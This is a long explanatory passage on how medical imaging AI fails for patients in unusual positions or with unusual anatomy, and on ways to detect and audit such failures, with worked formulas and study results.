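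Unusual anatomy can also cause errors in the correction step. Mitsuyama and colleagues found that their model sometimes classified a frontal film of a patient with a strongly curved spine as a side view. It also classified some PA films with a large heart as AP films, probably because AP films make the heart look larger. The models were trained and tested mostly on adults, and the data did not include films that show the trunk and limbs together.

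### Networks with rotation built in

A program that turns images upright can choose the wrong angle. Some researchers avoid this step by making the network itself equivariant to rotation. *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors* (2026) describes G-CNN as the first such design. The paper argues that a suitable design guarantees that a network treats rotated images consistently, while augmentation only encourages it.

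The basic method is to apply each filter in several orientations. Take the 3×3 filter from the earlier example, in which every row is (−1, 0, 1), and make four copies, each turned a further 90° anticlockwise. On a patch with a bright strip along its right side, the four copies give the responses

(3, 0, −3, 0)

If the patch turns 90° anticlockwise, so that the strip runs along the top, the responses become

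(0, 3, 0, −3)

The numbers are the same but shifted by one place. The strongest response is 3 both times, and its place in the list shows which way the edge faces. The next layer treats the four responses as a set and uses turned copies of its own filters, so the pattern carries through the network. All four copies share nine numbers, so the network learns an edge once instead of four times.

Four rotated copies of a filter cover only quarter-turns exactly, and adding copies to cover finer angles takes more computing. *GMR-Conv* reports that older designs of this kind needed more than three times as much graphics memory during training. Its filters are made of rings, each with a single value all the way round, so they look the same at any angle and need no copies. But a single ring-shaped filter can't distinguish a strip on the right from a strip on the left.

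Ring-shaped filters also bring back the left–right problem, because they look the same in a mirror. Let M stand for flipping an image. A network f that is equivariant to flips satisfies

f(Mx) = M f(x)

Flipping an image of a perfectly symmetrical jaw doesn't change it, so a network that is equivariant to mirroring must give each tooth the same label as its mirror image. It can't name one "left" and the other "right". Real jaws are not perfectly symmetrical, but Isensee and colleagues found that the clues to which side is which are faint. A network equivariant only to rotation doesn't have this problem, because rotation never turns a left hand into a right one.

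Recent tests on medical images favour these designs when the whole image is rotated. *SRE-Conv* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared its network with others on 16 medical image datasets, some 2D and some 3D. The SRE-Conv network classified rotated images more accurately on all 16, with fewer parameters. *GMR-Conv* used a harder comparison, a standard network trained on images at every angle. On images with no natural "up", such as cells under a microscope, the GMR-Conv network generally did better even without such training.

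*Augmented Equivariant Mesh Networks for Anatomical Segmentation* (2026) tested networks at angles outside their training range. The networks mark aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries) on three-dimensional surface models of blood vessels in the brain. All of them trained on shapes turned by up to 27° either way. When the researchers turned the shapes by 40°, the three equivariant versions had Dice scores of 0.94 to 0.96, while the best ordinary network scored 0.82. This is good evidence that networks with built-in symmetry can handle angles missing from training. However, marking a surface model is easier than reading a scan, because the model has no streaks and no neighbouring organs.

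The guarantee is easy to lose. *Improved Vessel Segmentation with Symmetric Rotation-Equivariant U-Net* (2025) points out that one common type of layer, which enlarges an image using learned filters, breaks the symmetry. A developer who adds rotation-equivariant filters to an existing network must therefore also replace those layers.

None of these comparisons involved patients in unusual postures. The guarantee covers only rotations of the whole image, so it doesn't help with a lowered arm or a patient who twists in front of an X-ray detector.

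### Simulating new views and new poses

Simulation can handle the twisted patient, because a computer can produce an X-ray from any angle using a CT scan. *Rapid patient-specific neural networks for intraoperative X-ray to volume registration* (Gopalakrishnan, Chlorogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called xvr that was built this way. During an operation, surgeons take X-rays with a movable machine called a C-arm. xvr works out where the machine was relative to the patient so that software can line up the X-ray with an earlier CT or MRI scan, but it doesn't look for disease.

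The team trained a network on synthetic X-rays from 2,245 scans that together cover the whole body. The virtual camera could move all the way around the patient and tilt by up to 60° towards the head or feet. Before an operation, the network trains for another five minutes on synthetic X-rays from the patient's own scan. It then estimates the camera's position from a real X-ray, and a second program adjusts the estimate until a synthetic X-ray from that position matches the real one.

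Errors in the table are distances between the true and estimated positions of landmarks in the body. All are medians except the 2.6 mm, which is a mean.

| Test set | Network alone | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Pelvis, 6 cadavers | 53.6 mm | 2.6 mm |
| Thigh bone, 5 cadavers | 74.7 mm | 8.0 mm |
| Brain vessels, 10 adults | 62.1 mm | 1.4 mm |
| Brain vessels, 4 newborns | Not given | 2.3 mm |
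| Skull, 50 patients, no training on their own scans | Not given | 1.2 mm |

The network alone is far too inaccurate for surgery, which needs errors of no more than a few millimetres. It only has to get close enough for the adjustment to succeed, and training on a variety of angles seems to help with that. On the three most difficult cadavers, an older method trained on real X-rays was off by an average of 122, 233 and 307 mm before any adjustment, while xvr's network was off by 39 to 49 mm. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues attribute the older method's large errors to steep angles, which are rare among real X-rays. But xvr's network was also trained on each cadaver's own scan, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the extra angles contributed.

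The most striking result came from the newborns, who had a malformation of a large vein in the brain that affects fewer than 1 in 50,000 babies. The network had first trained only on adult scans, but it then trained for five minutes on each baby's own MRI scan, and the adjustment step used that scan too. This shows that a network trained on adults can adapt quickly to a very different body, but not that it could read a newborn's X-ray without that baby's MRI scan. A trauma patient often arrives with no earlier scan to train on. The researchers add that for highly distinct anatomy, such as situs inversus, it may be better to train a new network entirely on the patient's own scan, which took 12 hours in their tests.

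xvr also treats the body as one rigid object. Gopalakrishnan, Dey and Golland (2025), in *PolyPose*, drop that assumption and let each bone move separately. Soft tissue follows a weighted mixture of the bones' movements. A point x in the body moves to

Φ(x) = exp( Σ wₖ log Tₖ / Σ wₖ ) x, where wₖ = mₖ / (1 + dₖ²)

Here Tₖ is the rotation and shift of bone k, mₖ is the bone's share of the total bone volume, and dₖ is its distance from the point. The logarithm turns each movement into six numbers that can be averaged, and exp turns the average back into a movement. If a point is 20 mm from one bone and 60 mm from another of the same size, the nearer bone gets about 90% of the weight.

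The researchers tested this on the cadaver whose legs had moved most between its CT scan and its X-rays, using only two X-rays taken about 30° apart. When the program treated the body as one rigid object, the HD95 was 4.0 for the left thigh bone and 6.5 for the right (the paper gives no unit). When the bones could move separately, it fell to 1.0 and 1.4. The test used one body with three moving bones, but it shows that a few rigid parts can describe a change of posture that no single rotation can.

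*PolyPose* matches an existing scan to new X-rays. It doesn't create training images, but a developer could use its formula to make them, for example by bending an elbow in a CT scan. The formula stretches the image smoothly, so it can't separate body parts that touch. The paper notes that the method can't open a jaw, for example. An arm resting against the patient's side would probably cause the same problem.

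Moving the arm in a finished CT image would also leave its streaks behind in the liver. To put the streaks in the right place, a developer would have to simulate the scan itself. Laufer, Mairhöfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Pose Assessment Using a CT-Based Framework for Synthetic Data Generation* that simple ray tracing can't do this because it leaves out beam hardening. They simulated 20 billion X-ray paths for each synthetic radiograph, and a CT scan would need a great many such views.

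Organs also shift when a patient changes posture. *Depth to Anatomy* (Kats, Geissler and colleagues, 2026) mentions SMPL-A, a computer model of the body whose organs change shape with the pose, but it needs a surface model of the patient's whole body. None of these teams used repositioned limbs to train a program that outlines organs or finds injuries in CT scans.

### Positioning the patient better

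Laufer and colleagues made their synthetic X-rays for a different purpose, to catch a bad position before anyone takes the picture. A turn of a few degrees can hide the ankle's joint space, and the radiographer can't see the bones while positioning the foot. They mounted two depth cameras on an X-ray machine to measure the distance to each point on the skin. A network predicts from the depth images whether an X-ray of the ankle would be good enough to use.

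Training such a network requires many examples of bad positions, but X-raying healthy people to get them would be hard to justify. The team therefore took 17 ankles from the CT scans of 10 patients and turned each one through 90° in half-degree steps. This gave 3,077 poses, each with depth images and a synthetic X-ray. Four radiologists rated the X-rays from 1 (ideal) to 3 (inadequate), and a rating of 2.5 or more meant the X-ray would have to be repeated.

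The researchers then trained the network further on real depth images and compared it with one that had skipped the synthetic stage. On two cadaver legs, the share of predictions within half a grade of the radiologists' rating rose by 11 percentage points to 90%. The network also correctly classified 93% of poses as usable or unusable, up from 89%. But the share of unusable poses it caught fell from 91% to 88%. The drop is small compared with the variation between training runs, but the researchers note that missing an unusable pose is the more serious error.

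They also tested the system on 18 healthy volunteers aged 21 to 33, where the synthetic training raised the share of correct usable-or-unusable decisions from 82% to 85%. Nobody X-rayed the volunteers, so the researchers counted the textbook position as good and two other positions as bad. The study covers one joint in one X-ray room and didn't measure whether the system prevents repeat X-rays.

Kats and colleagues use a depth camera to position the table of an MRI scanner. From a single depth image of the body's surface, their network estimates where 41 organs and bones are, so that the table can move the one being scanned to the centre of the scanner. The edges of the boxes it predicted around them were off by about 11 mm on average, and the researchers consider 10 to 20 mm accurate enough. But they trained the network on people lying on their backs in a standard position and warn that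 it may be sensitive to other poses, so this remedy could also fail when the position is unfamiliar. It also moves only the table, so it doesn't correct how the patient's arms and legs are placed.

Depth cameras help least with the patients who are hardest to position. If a man with a broken shoulder can't raise his arm, the radiographer already knows that the position is wrong, and a camera can only confirm it. For an X-ray, staff can sometimes move the machine instead of the patient. In their simulation, Laufer and colleagues moved the virtual X-ray source around the ankle because that gives the same view as turning the leg. Moving the machine doesn't help with a CT scan, because the scanner already measures from every side and the arms are in the way from some of them.

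## Can a failure be noticed before it harms a patient?

Even with better training and positioning, some patients will be imaged in positions a model handles badly. A hospital can look for these weaknesses before it starts using the model. Afterwards, software can check each result and warn the doctor about suspicious ones, but this helps only if the doctor acts on the warning.

### What an average hides

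Suppose a model outlines the liver in 100 scans. In 97 of them it has a Dice score of 0.95, and in the other three, where the patients lay in an unusual position, it scores 0.30. The average is

(97 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.30) / 100 = 0.93

An average score of 0.93 can hide failures, because a model that scored 0.93 on every scan would have the same average with no bad outlines. The median and the 5th percentile hide them too, since both are 0.95 when fewer than 5% of the scans went wrong. Counting the scans that score below some limit, such as 0.7, does reveal them.

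In *Toward Detecting and Addressing Corner Cases* (2023), Rajamani, Rajamani and colleagues trained a network to outline the heart muscle and the two ventricles on MRI scans from a public collection. Its average scores were high, but its scores on one patient's scan were 41% to 63% below average, depending on the structure. In four of that scan's eight slices, the network labelled the left ventricle as heart muscle and the heart muscle as the right ventricle, an arrangement that no heart can have.

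The team found this scan by calculating, for each structure, what share of scans scored the same or worse. A scan that ranks near the bottom for all three structures stands out. They then switched to a different saved version of the network, which raised the scores on this scan by 38% to 46%. But they chose that version by looking at this patient's results, so the gain doesn't show that it would do better on another difficult patient. Nothing suggests that this patient lay in an unusual position.

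A test can also miss a weakness because it includes too few of the patients who would reveal it. If 1 patient in 100 lies in a certain position, a random test set of 100 scans has a 37% chance of including none. Even if the model gets all ten such patients in a test right, its true failure rate for that position could still be as high as 26%.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Breaking results down by patient group makes rare failures easier to find, as it did for the Adelaide hip-fracture model's errors on diseased bone. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, turned this kind of investigation into a procedure that either a developer or a hospital can follow. Oakden-Rayner is one of the authors, and the hip-fracture model is their main example. The procedure has five steps:

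1. Scoping: the auditors write down what the model is for, who will use it and what benefit the hospital expects. They also list outcomes that must never happen, such as surgery on the wrong limb.
2. Mapping: they trace how an image reaches the model and what staff do with the answer, then list what could go wrong and rank the risks.
3. Artifact collection: they gather earlier test results, a description of the training data and images to test.
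4. Testing: they study individual errors, compare groups of patients and try to provoke failures with altered images.
5. Reflection: they decide what to change. A developer can retrain the model or move its threshold. A hospital can add human checks, restrict the model's use or withdraw it.

The hip-fracture audit scored each risk from 1 to 4 for severity and for frequency. A frequency of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months. Auditors often multiply such scores. Suppose a program labels organs on the wrong side in patients with mirrored anatomy, which is catastrophic but very rare (4 × 1 = 4). It also mistakes streaks from lowered arms for small injuries, which is less serious but happens daily (2 × 4 = 8). The second error ranks higher, although the first could do more harm to a patient. Liu and colleagues warn that the scores only help to set priorities and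 don't measure safety.

Auditors can add a third score for how likely staff are to notice a failure in time. The hip-fracture audit left it out because staff could not easily detect most of the failures during their normal work, so nearly all the scores would have been the same.

Auditors find a problem with position only if they identify position as a risk during mapping. Studies usually report patient characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and other illnesses, but not how the patient lay. The auditors might also have to look at the scans to see where the arms were, because a CT file header may not record it.

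Small groups also produce false patterns. Auditors who compare 20 groups that don't really differ, at the usual 5% significance level, have about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend treating such findings as leads to confirm in a larger sample. Their paper is a proposal illustrated with examples and did not test whether audits reduce harm.

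Auditing a model becomes harder once a hospital starts using it, because nobody routinely records the correct answer for each patient. The hospital may have only incident reports and user complaints, which leave out every failure that nobody noticed. This is a reason to check each result automatically.

### Measuring how unusual a scan is

One way to produce a warning is to measure how far a new scan lies from the training scans. While a network processes a scan, it calculates intermediate numbers called features. Software can compare a new scan's features with those of the training scans using the Mahalanobis distance, D:

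D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of features for the new scan and μ is their average over the training scans. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The distance is large when a scan differs from the average in a way that training scans rarely do.

For example, if two uncorrelated features have averages of 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25, D² is the sum of each feature's squared difference from its average divided by its variance. The point (2, 0) has D² = 4/4 = 1, and the point (0, 2) has D² = 4/0.25 = 16. Both points are two units from the average, but the second feature varies much less in the training scans, so a two-unit difference in that feature is much more unusual.

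The formula can also detect unusual combinations of values that are ordinary on their own. If two features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the point (1, 1) has a D² of about 1.05, while (1, −1), a pair that almost never occurs, has a D² of 20. A scan of a patient lying in an unusual position could similarly show familiar organs in an unfamiliar arrangement.

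*Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Woodland, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on networks that outline the liver. Using all the features worked poorly. For one MRI network, inverting the covariance matrix took 2.6 hours and storing the result took 75.5 GB. The new scans had distances about a million times larger than the training scans did, whether the network had outlined them well or badly. One likely reason is that 337 training scans are far too few to estimate how so many features vary together.

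The team therefore compressed the features first, for example by keeping only the main directions in which the training scans differ. They also tried a simpler measure, the distance from a new scan to one of its nearest neighbours among the training scans. A third method used the network's confidence. The table gives each method's best AUC, which here is the chance that a badly outlined scan gets a higher warning score than a well outlined one. A scan counted as badly outlined if its Dice score was below 0.95, or below 0.80 for the second network.

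| Network | Scans tested | Badly outlined | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MRI network | 27 | 14 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Second MRI network | 352 | 7 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Third MRI network | 352 | 349 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| CT network | 248 | 22 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The Mahalanobis distance did well on MRI and poorly on CT, the type of scan that matters most in trauma. The CT result is hard to interpret because the network's Dice scores averaged 0.97 with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so most of the 22 "badly outlined" scans were probably just below 0.95. The distance may have failed to flag them because their errors were small.

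The MRI results are less impressive than they look. The third network outlined only three scans well, so its AUC depends heavily on those three. Woodland and colleagues also chose the best settings for each method using the same scans they report on, which tends to inflate the scores.

The second network gives the best idea of how often a doctor would get false alarms, because its failures were rare. To catch 90% of them with the Mahalanobis distance, the software also had to flag 34% of the well-outlined scans, which is about 117 false alarms for six or seven real failures.

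The team did not test the method on patients in unusual positions. The closest case is a patient with a large liver tumour. All six of this patient's scans scored noticeably high on both distance measures, but the network had outlined some of them much better than others. The scores correctly flagged the patient as unusual but did not show which outlines were wrong.

The Mahalanobis distance could also miss an unusual position because it treats the training scans as a single cloud around one average. If half of the patients had both arms up and half had both arms down, the average would lie between the two groups. A scan that fell there, perhaps with one arm up, would look typical even if no training scan resembled it. The nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem because it compares the new scan with individual training scans.

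### Learning from examples of the wrong kind of scan

The Mahalanobis distance needs no examples of unusual scans, but Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan found that a few examples help considerably (*Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, 2025). Their program, RF-Deep, checks a network that outlines lung tumours. The network uses SMIT, the pretrained design from the heart study. A hospital might mistakenly send it scans of the abdomen, for example, or of lungs with a different disease.

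RF-Deep cuts out four blocks per scan around the places where the network has drawn a tumour and extracts 1,488 features from each block. A random forest, which combines the votes of 1,000 decision trees, then uses these features to classify whether the scan is the kind the network is meant for. Training the forest on lung cancer scans and scans of other kinds, about 20 of each, was enough for an average AUC above 0.90.

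The table shows how many scans of the wrong kind went undetected when the researchers set the threshold to accept 95% of the lung cancer scans. For the last column, the forest was trained without the kind of scan in each row.

| Scans without lung cancer | Mahalanobis distance | RF-Deep | RF-Deep, kind not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in the lung | 45.1% | 15.2% | 25.7% |
| Chest, negative Covid-19 test | 58.5% | 25.5% | 43.2% |
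| Kidney cancer | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Healthy pancreas | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Scans of a different part of the body were easy to detect. Chest scans were much harder, and RF-Deep missed more of them if its training had not included that kind of scan. The distance method and the forest both used features from the same network, so the difference between them comes from the forest's training examples and how it uses them.

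The network's output would have given little warning, because it marked at least one tumour in almost 90% of the scans that were not of lung cancer patients. The remaining scans are a limitation for RF-Deep, which needs a predicted tumour to locate the region it examines.

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan tested other diseases and body regions, but not unusual positions. A scan of a trauma patient with lowered arms is more like the chest scans than the kidney scans, because it shows the expected body region and only part of the image is unfamiliar. So the last column is probably the best guide to how RF-Deep would handle a position nobody thought to include.

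A useful warning has to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. A developer could train the forest on 20 scans with the arms down, and it might learn to recognise that position well, but the model might read many of those scans correctly. A program that flagged every scan with the arms down would have flagged nearly all the trauma patients in the Oxford audit, and staff could already see the position for themselves.

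### Disagreement between models

A network's own uncertainty can miss wrong answers. Vision-language models rarely answered "Unsure", even about images they often misread, and segmentation networks can be overconfident too. In *IMPACT-Seg*, Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026) compared a single network's uncertainty with disagreement between several networks. Their program outlines 126 structures in CT and MRI scans.

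For each voxel, a network gives every possible label a probability. The usual measure of its uncertainty is entropy:

H = −(Σ p log p) / log 127

The sum runs over the 126 structures and the background. H is 0 when one label has all the probability and 1 when every label is equally likely. If a network divides its probability evenly between spleen and stomach, H is 0.14. If it gives "spleen" 99% and "stomach" 1%, H is 0.01 even if the voxel belongs to the stomach, so entropy can't reveal a confident mistake.

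To measure disagreement, the researchers trained five models of the same design on different selections of the data. The score for a voxel is the share of models that did not choose the most popular label:

U = 1 − (votes for the most popular label) / 5

If four models output "spleen" and one outputs "stomach", U is 0.2. The software averages U over the whole outline. Hémon and colleagues counted an outline as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.7, and checked how well each measure ranked failures above successes. They did this for two designs, one that processes five neighbouring slices at a time and one that processes three-dimensional blocks.

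| AUC for detecting failures | CT, slices | CT, blocks | MRI, slices | MRI, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among five models | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Disagreement between the two designs | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Entropy of a single model | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Size of the outline alone | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Disagreement among the five models detected failures best in every column. For the design that reads blocks, entropy did worse than assuming that small structures are the most likely to fail. Among structures of similar size, disagreement still had an AUC of 0.89 to 0.95, so it does more than pick out small organs.

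A doctor who reviewed the 20% of outlines with the most disagreement would see 75% of the failures for one design and 81% for the other. Each CT scan had about 72 structures, so the doctor would have to check around 14 outlines per patient. This may be practical when planning radiotherapy, which is what the program is for, but probably not while a trauma patient is bleeding. Computing time is less of an obstacle, since the five models together took under a minute for a whole-body CT.

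The AUCs may partly reflect how the researchers defined failure. TotalSegmentator's outlines matched the reference outlines almost perfectly for 9.7% of the structures in the CT scans, which suggests that some references may be its own uncorrected output. In those cases, a "failure" could be a disagreement with TotalSegmentator rather than an error.

This method does not catch two kinds of failure. If a model misses a structure completely, there is no outline to score. This happened 75 times with one design and 88 times with the other, and Hémon and colleagues count these failures as undetectable. Models can also make the same mistake. In one chest scan, both designs outlined the ribs and vertebrae but numbered them one level off.

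Disagreement between models might not reveal failures on unusual anatomy, mainly because the models can make the same mistake. Models trained on the same kind of patients are likely to learn the same anatomical prior. For example, all seven of Luo and colleagues' networks labelled a left adrenal gland in every patient who no longer had one, so they would not have disagreed about whether it was there. Scans with lowered arms might be different, because streaks and unfamiliar surroundings could cause each model to make a different error. Hémon and colleagues' main results don't show whether this happens, because they group structures by size and don't compare patients by position.

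### Rules written by hand

Some mistakes are obvious to anyone who knows anatomy, even if every model agrees on them. A developer can write that knowledge down as rules and apply them to a finished outline. Krishnaswamy, Thiriveedhi and colleagues (2024), in *Rule-based outlier detection of AI-generated anatomy segmentations*, did this for 9.5 million outlines that TotalSegmentator had produced from more than 125,000 CT scans of people in a lung cancer screening trial. No expert could have checked that many by hand. They used four rules:

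- The scan must show at least one empty slice above and below the structure, or part of it may be cut off.
- The outline must be a single connected piece.
- A structure named "left" must lie on the left, and one named "right" on the right.
- The outline must have a volume of at least 5 ml.

The rules need no training and give a clear reason for each warning. Applying them also makes the volumes of left and right ribs more similar, which suggests that they remove some bad outlines. But each rule is crude. A perfect outline fails the second rule if a single stray voxel lies beside it, yet an outline of only one voxel passes. The researchers chose 5 ml as the threshold because it is the average volume of an adrenal gland, the smallest organ on the list. If gland sizes are spread evenly around that average, about half of healthy adrenal glands would fail.

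The rules also can't detect when an outline doesn't follow the edge of the organ or has the wrong name. In one scan that passed, TotalSegmentator had labelled part of a vertebra as the twelfth rib.

A correct outline can break the rules if the patient is injured. A spleen torn in two is no longer one connected piece, so the second rule would flag an accurate outline of it. A rule that holds for almost everyone still needs exceptions for unusual cases, which is the difficulty Davis and Marcus describe with writing down common sense.

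The rule about sides can catch mistakes in patients with mirrored organs, but it can also reject correct outlines. A kidney is named for the side it is on, so the rule correctly flags the mistake if a model relies on the neighbouring liver and calls a mirrored patient's left kidney "right". But heart chambers are named for their structure. In complete situs inversus, the left ventricle lies towards the patient's right, so the rule could reject a correct outline of it. A rule that the liver must be on the right would reject a correct liver outline in every such patient.

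Krishnaswamy and colleagues did not test their rules on mirrored organs. If 1 person in 10,000 has mirrored organs, the roughly 26,000 people scanned in the trial probably included two or three. Nearly every warning about the wrong side would then come from a labelling error. Software that automatically swapped the labels would usually be right, but it would make a serious mistake in the few mirrored patients by replacing correct labels with wrong ones. Showing the scan to a person, who can check the patient's records, would be safer.

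### The doctor as the last check

The person who receives these warnings may already trust the model. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer, and it can grow as the machine improves. Woodland and colleagues describe an earlier liver program whose outlines were clinically acceptable in 96% of test scans. The two scans it outlined poorly showed a stent and fluid in the abdomen, neither of which had appeared in training. Bleeding from an injury can also leave fluid around the liver, so the program could outline a trauma patient's liver poorly too. A doctor who has just approved dozens of good outlines may not look closely at that one.

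Over-reliance on a model can increase the number of missed fractures. Suppose a doctor working alone and a model each miss 10% of fractures, and their misses are unrelated. A doctor who reads the whole scan and also checks the model's findings would miss only 1% of fractures, while a doctor who looks only at the areas the model marks would miss at least 10%.

People and models may make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues attribute 60% to 70% of human errors in medical imaging to failures of perception, such as not searching the whole image or stopping after finding one abnormality. Software doesn't stop searching after finding one broken rib, which could help with trauma patients who have several injuries. But the errors aren't always independent. In the Melbourne study of supine chest films, both the radiologists and the program missed most of the collapsed lungs, probably because many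 were not visible.

Inoue and colleagues' study provides some evidence that doctors don't simply accept what a model marks. More than a third of the model's detections were wrong, but the surgeons who used it didn't lose precision, so they must have rejected many of its false alarms. The test was small, though, and people may be more careful in a study than at the end of a night shift. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan also warn that over-reliance could gradually erode specialists' skills, citing research on colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues.

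A doctor who gets 117 false alarms for every six or seven real failures has good reason to start ignoring the warnings. The studies of RF-Deep, IMPACT-Seg and the liver networks measured how well software ranks scans or outlines, but not whether a warning changes what a doctor does.

### What the developer tells the hospital

A hospital can avoid some failures by not using a model on patients it wasn't meant for. Regulators require developers to state a device's intended use. Under the FDA guidance that Liu and colleagues quote, this statement should describe the disease and the patients the device is for. Liu and colleagues recommend that a hospital compare the statement with how it plans to use the device and investigate any mismatch.

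A description of the disease and the patients can leave out position. "Adults with suspected abdominal injury" covers both a man with his arms above his head and a man with one arm across his chest. To judge whether a model suits both, a hospital needs to know which positions and views the developer included in training and testing, and which scans it excluded.

The audit described the Adelaide hip-fracture model's intended function as detecting fractures at the upper end of the thigh bone. That description does not mention that the developers had excluded hips with metalwork and patients without a frontal film. Liu and colleagues recommend two documents that would reveal such gaps: a datasheet describing how the developer collected and labelled the images, and a diagram showing each step from the scanner to the model, including any exclusions. They also ask developers to let hospitals test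 a model on their own cases, for example through a web page, which would not require access to the model's code.

Software can enforce some limits. A program like Mitsuyama and colleagues', which recognises the view and rotation of a chest film, could stop a side view or an upside-down image from reaching a model built for upright frontal films. The program has no category for a lowered arm, so the hospital would still depend on the radiographer knowing about that limit.
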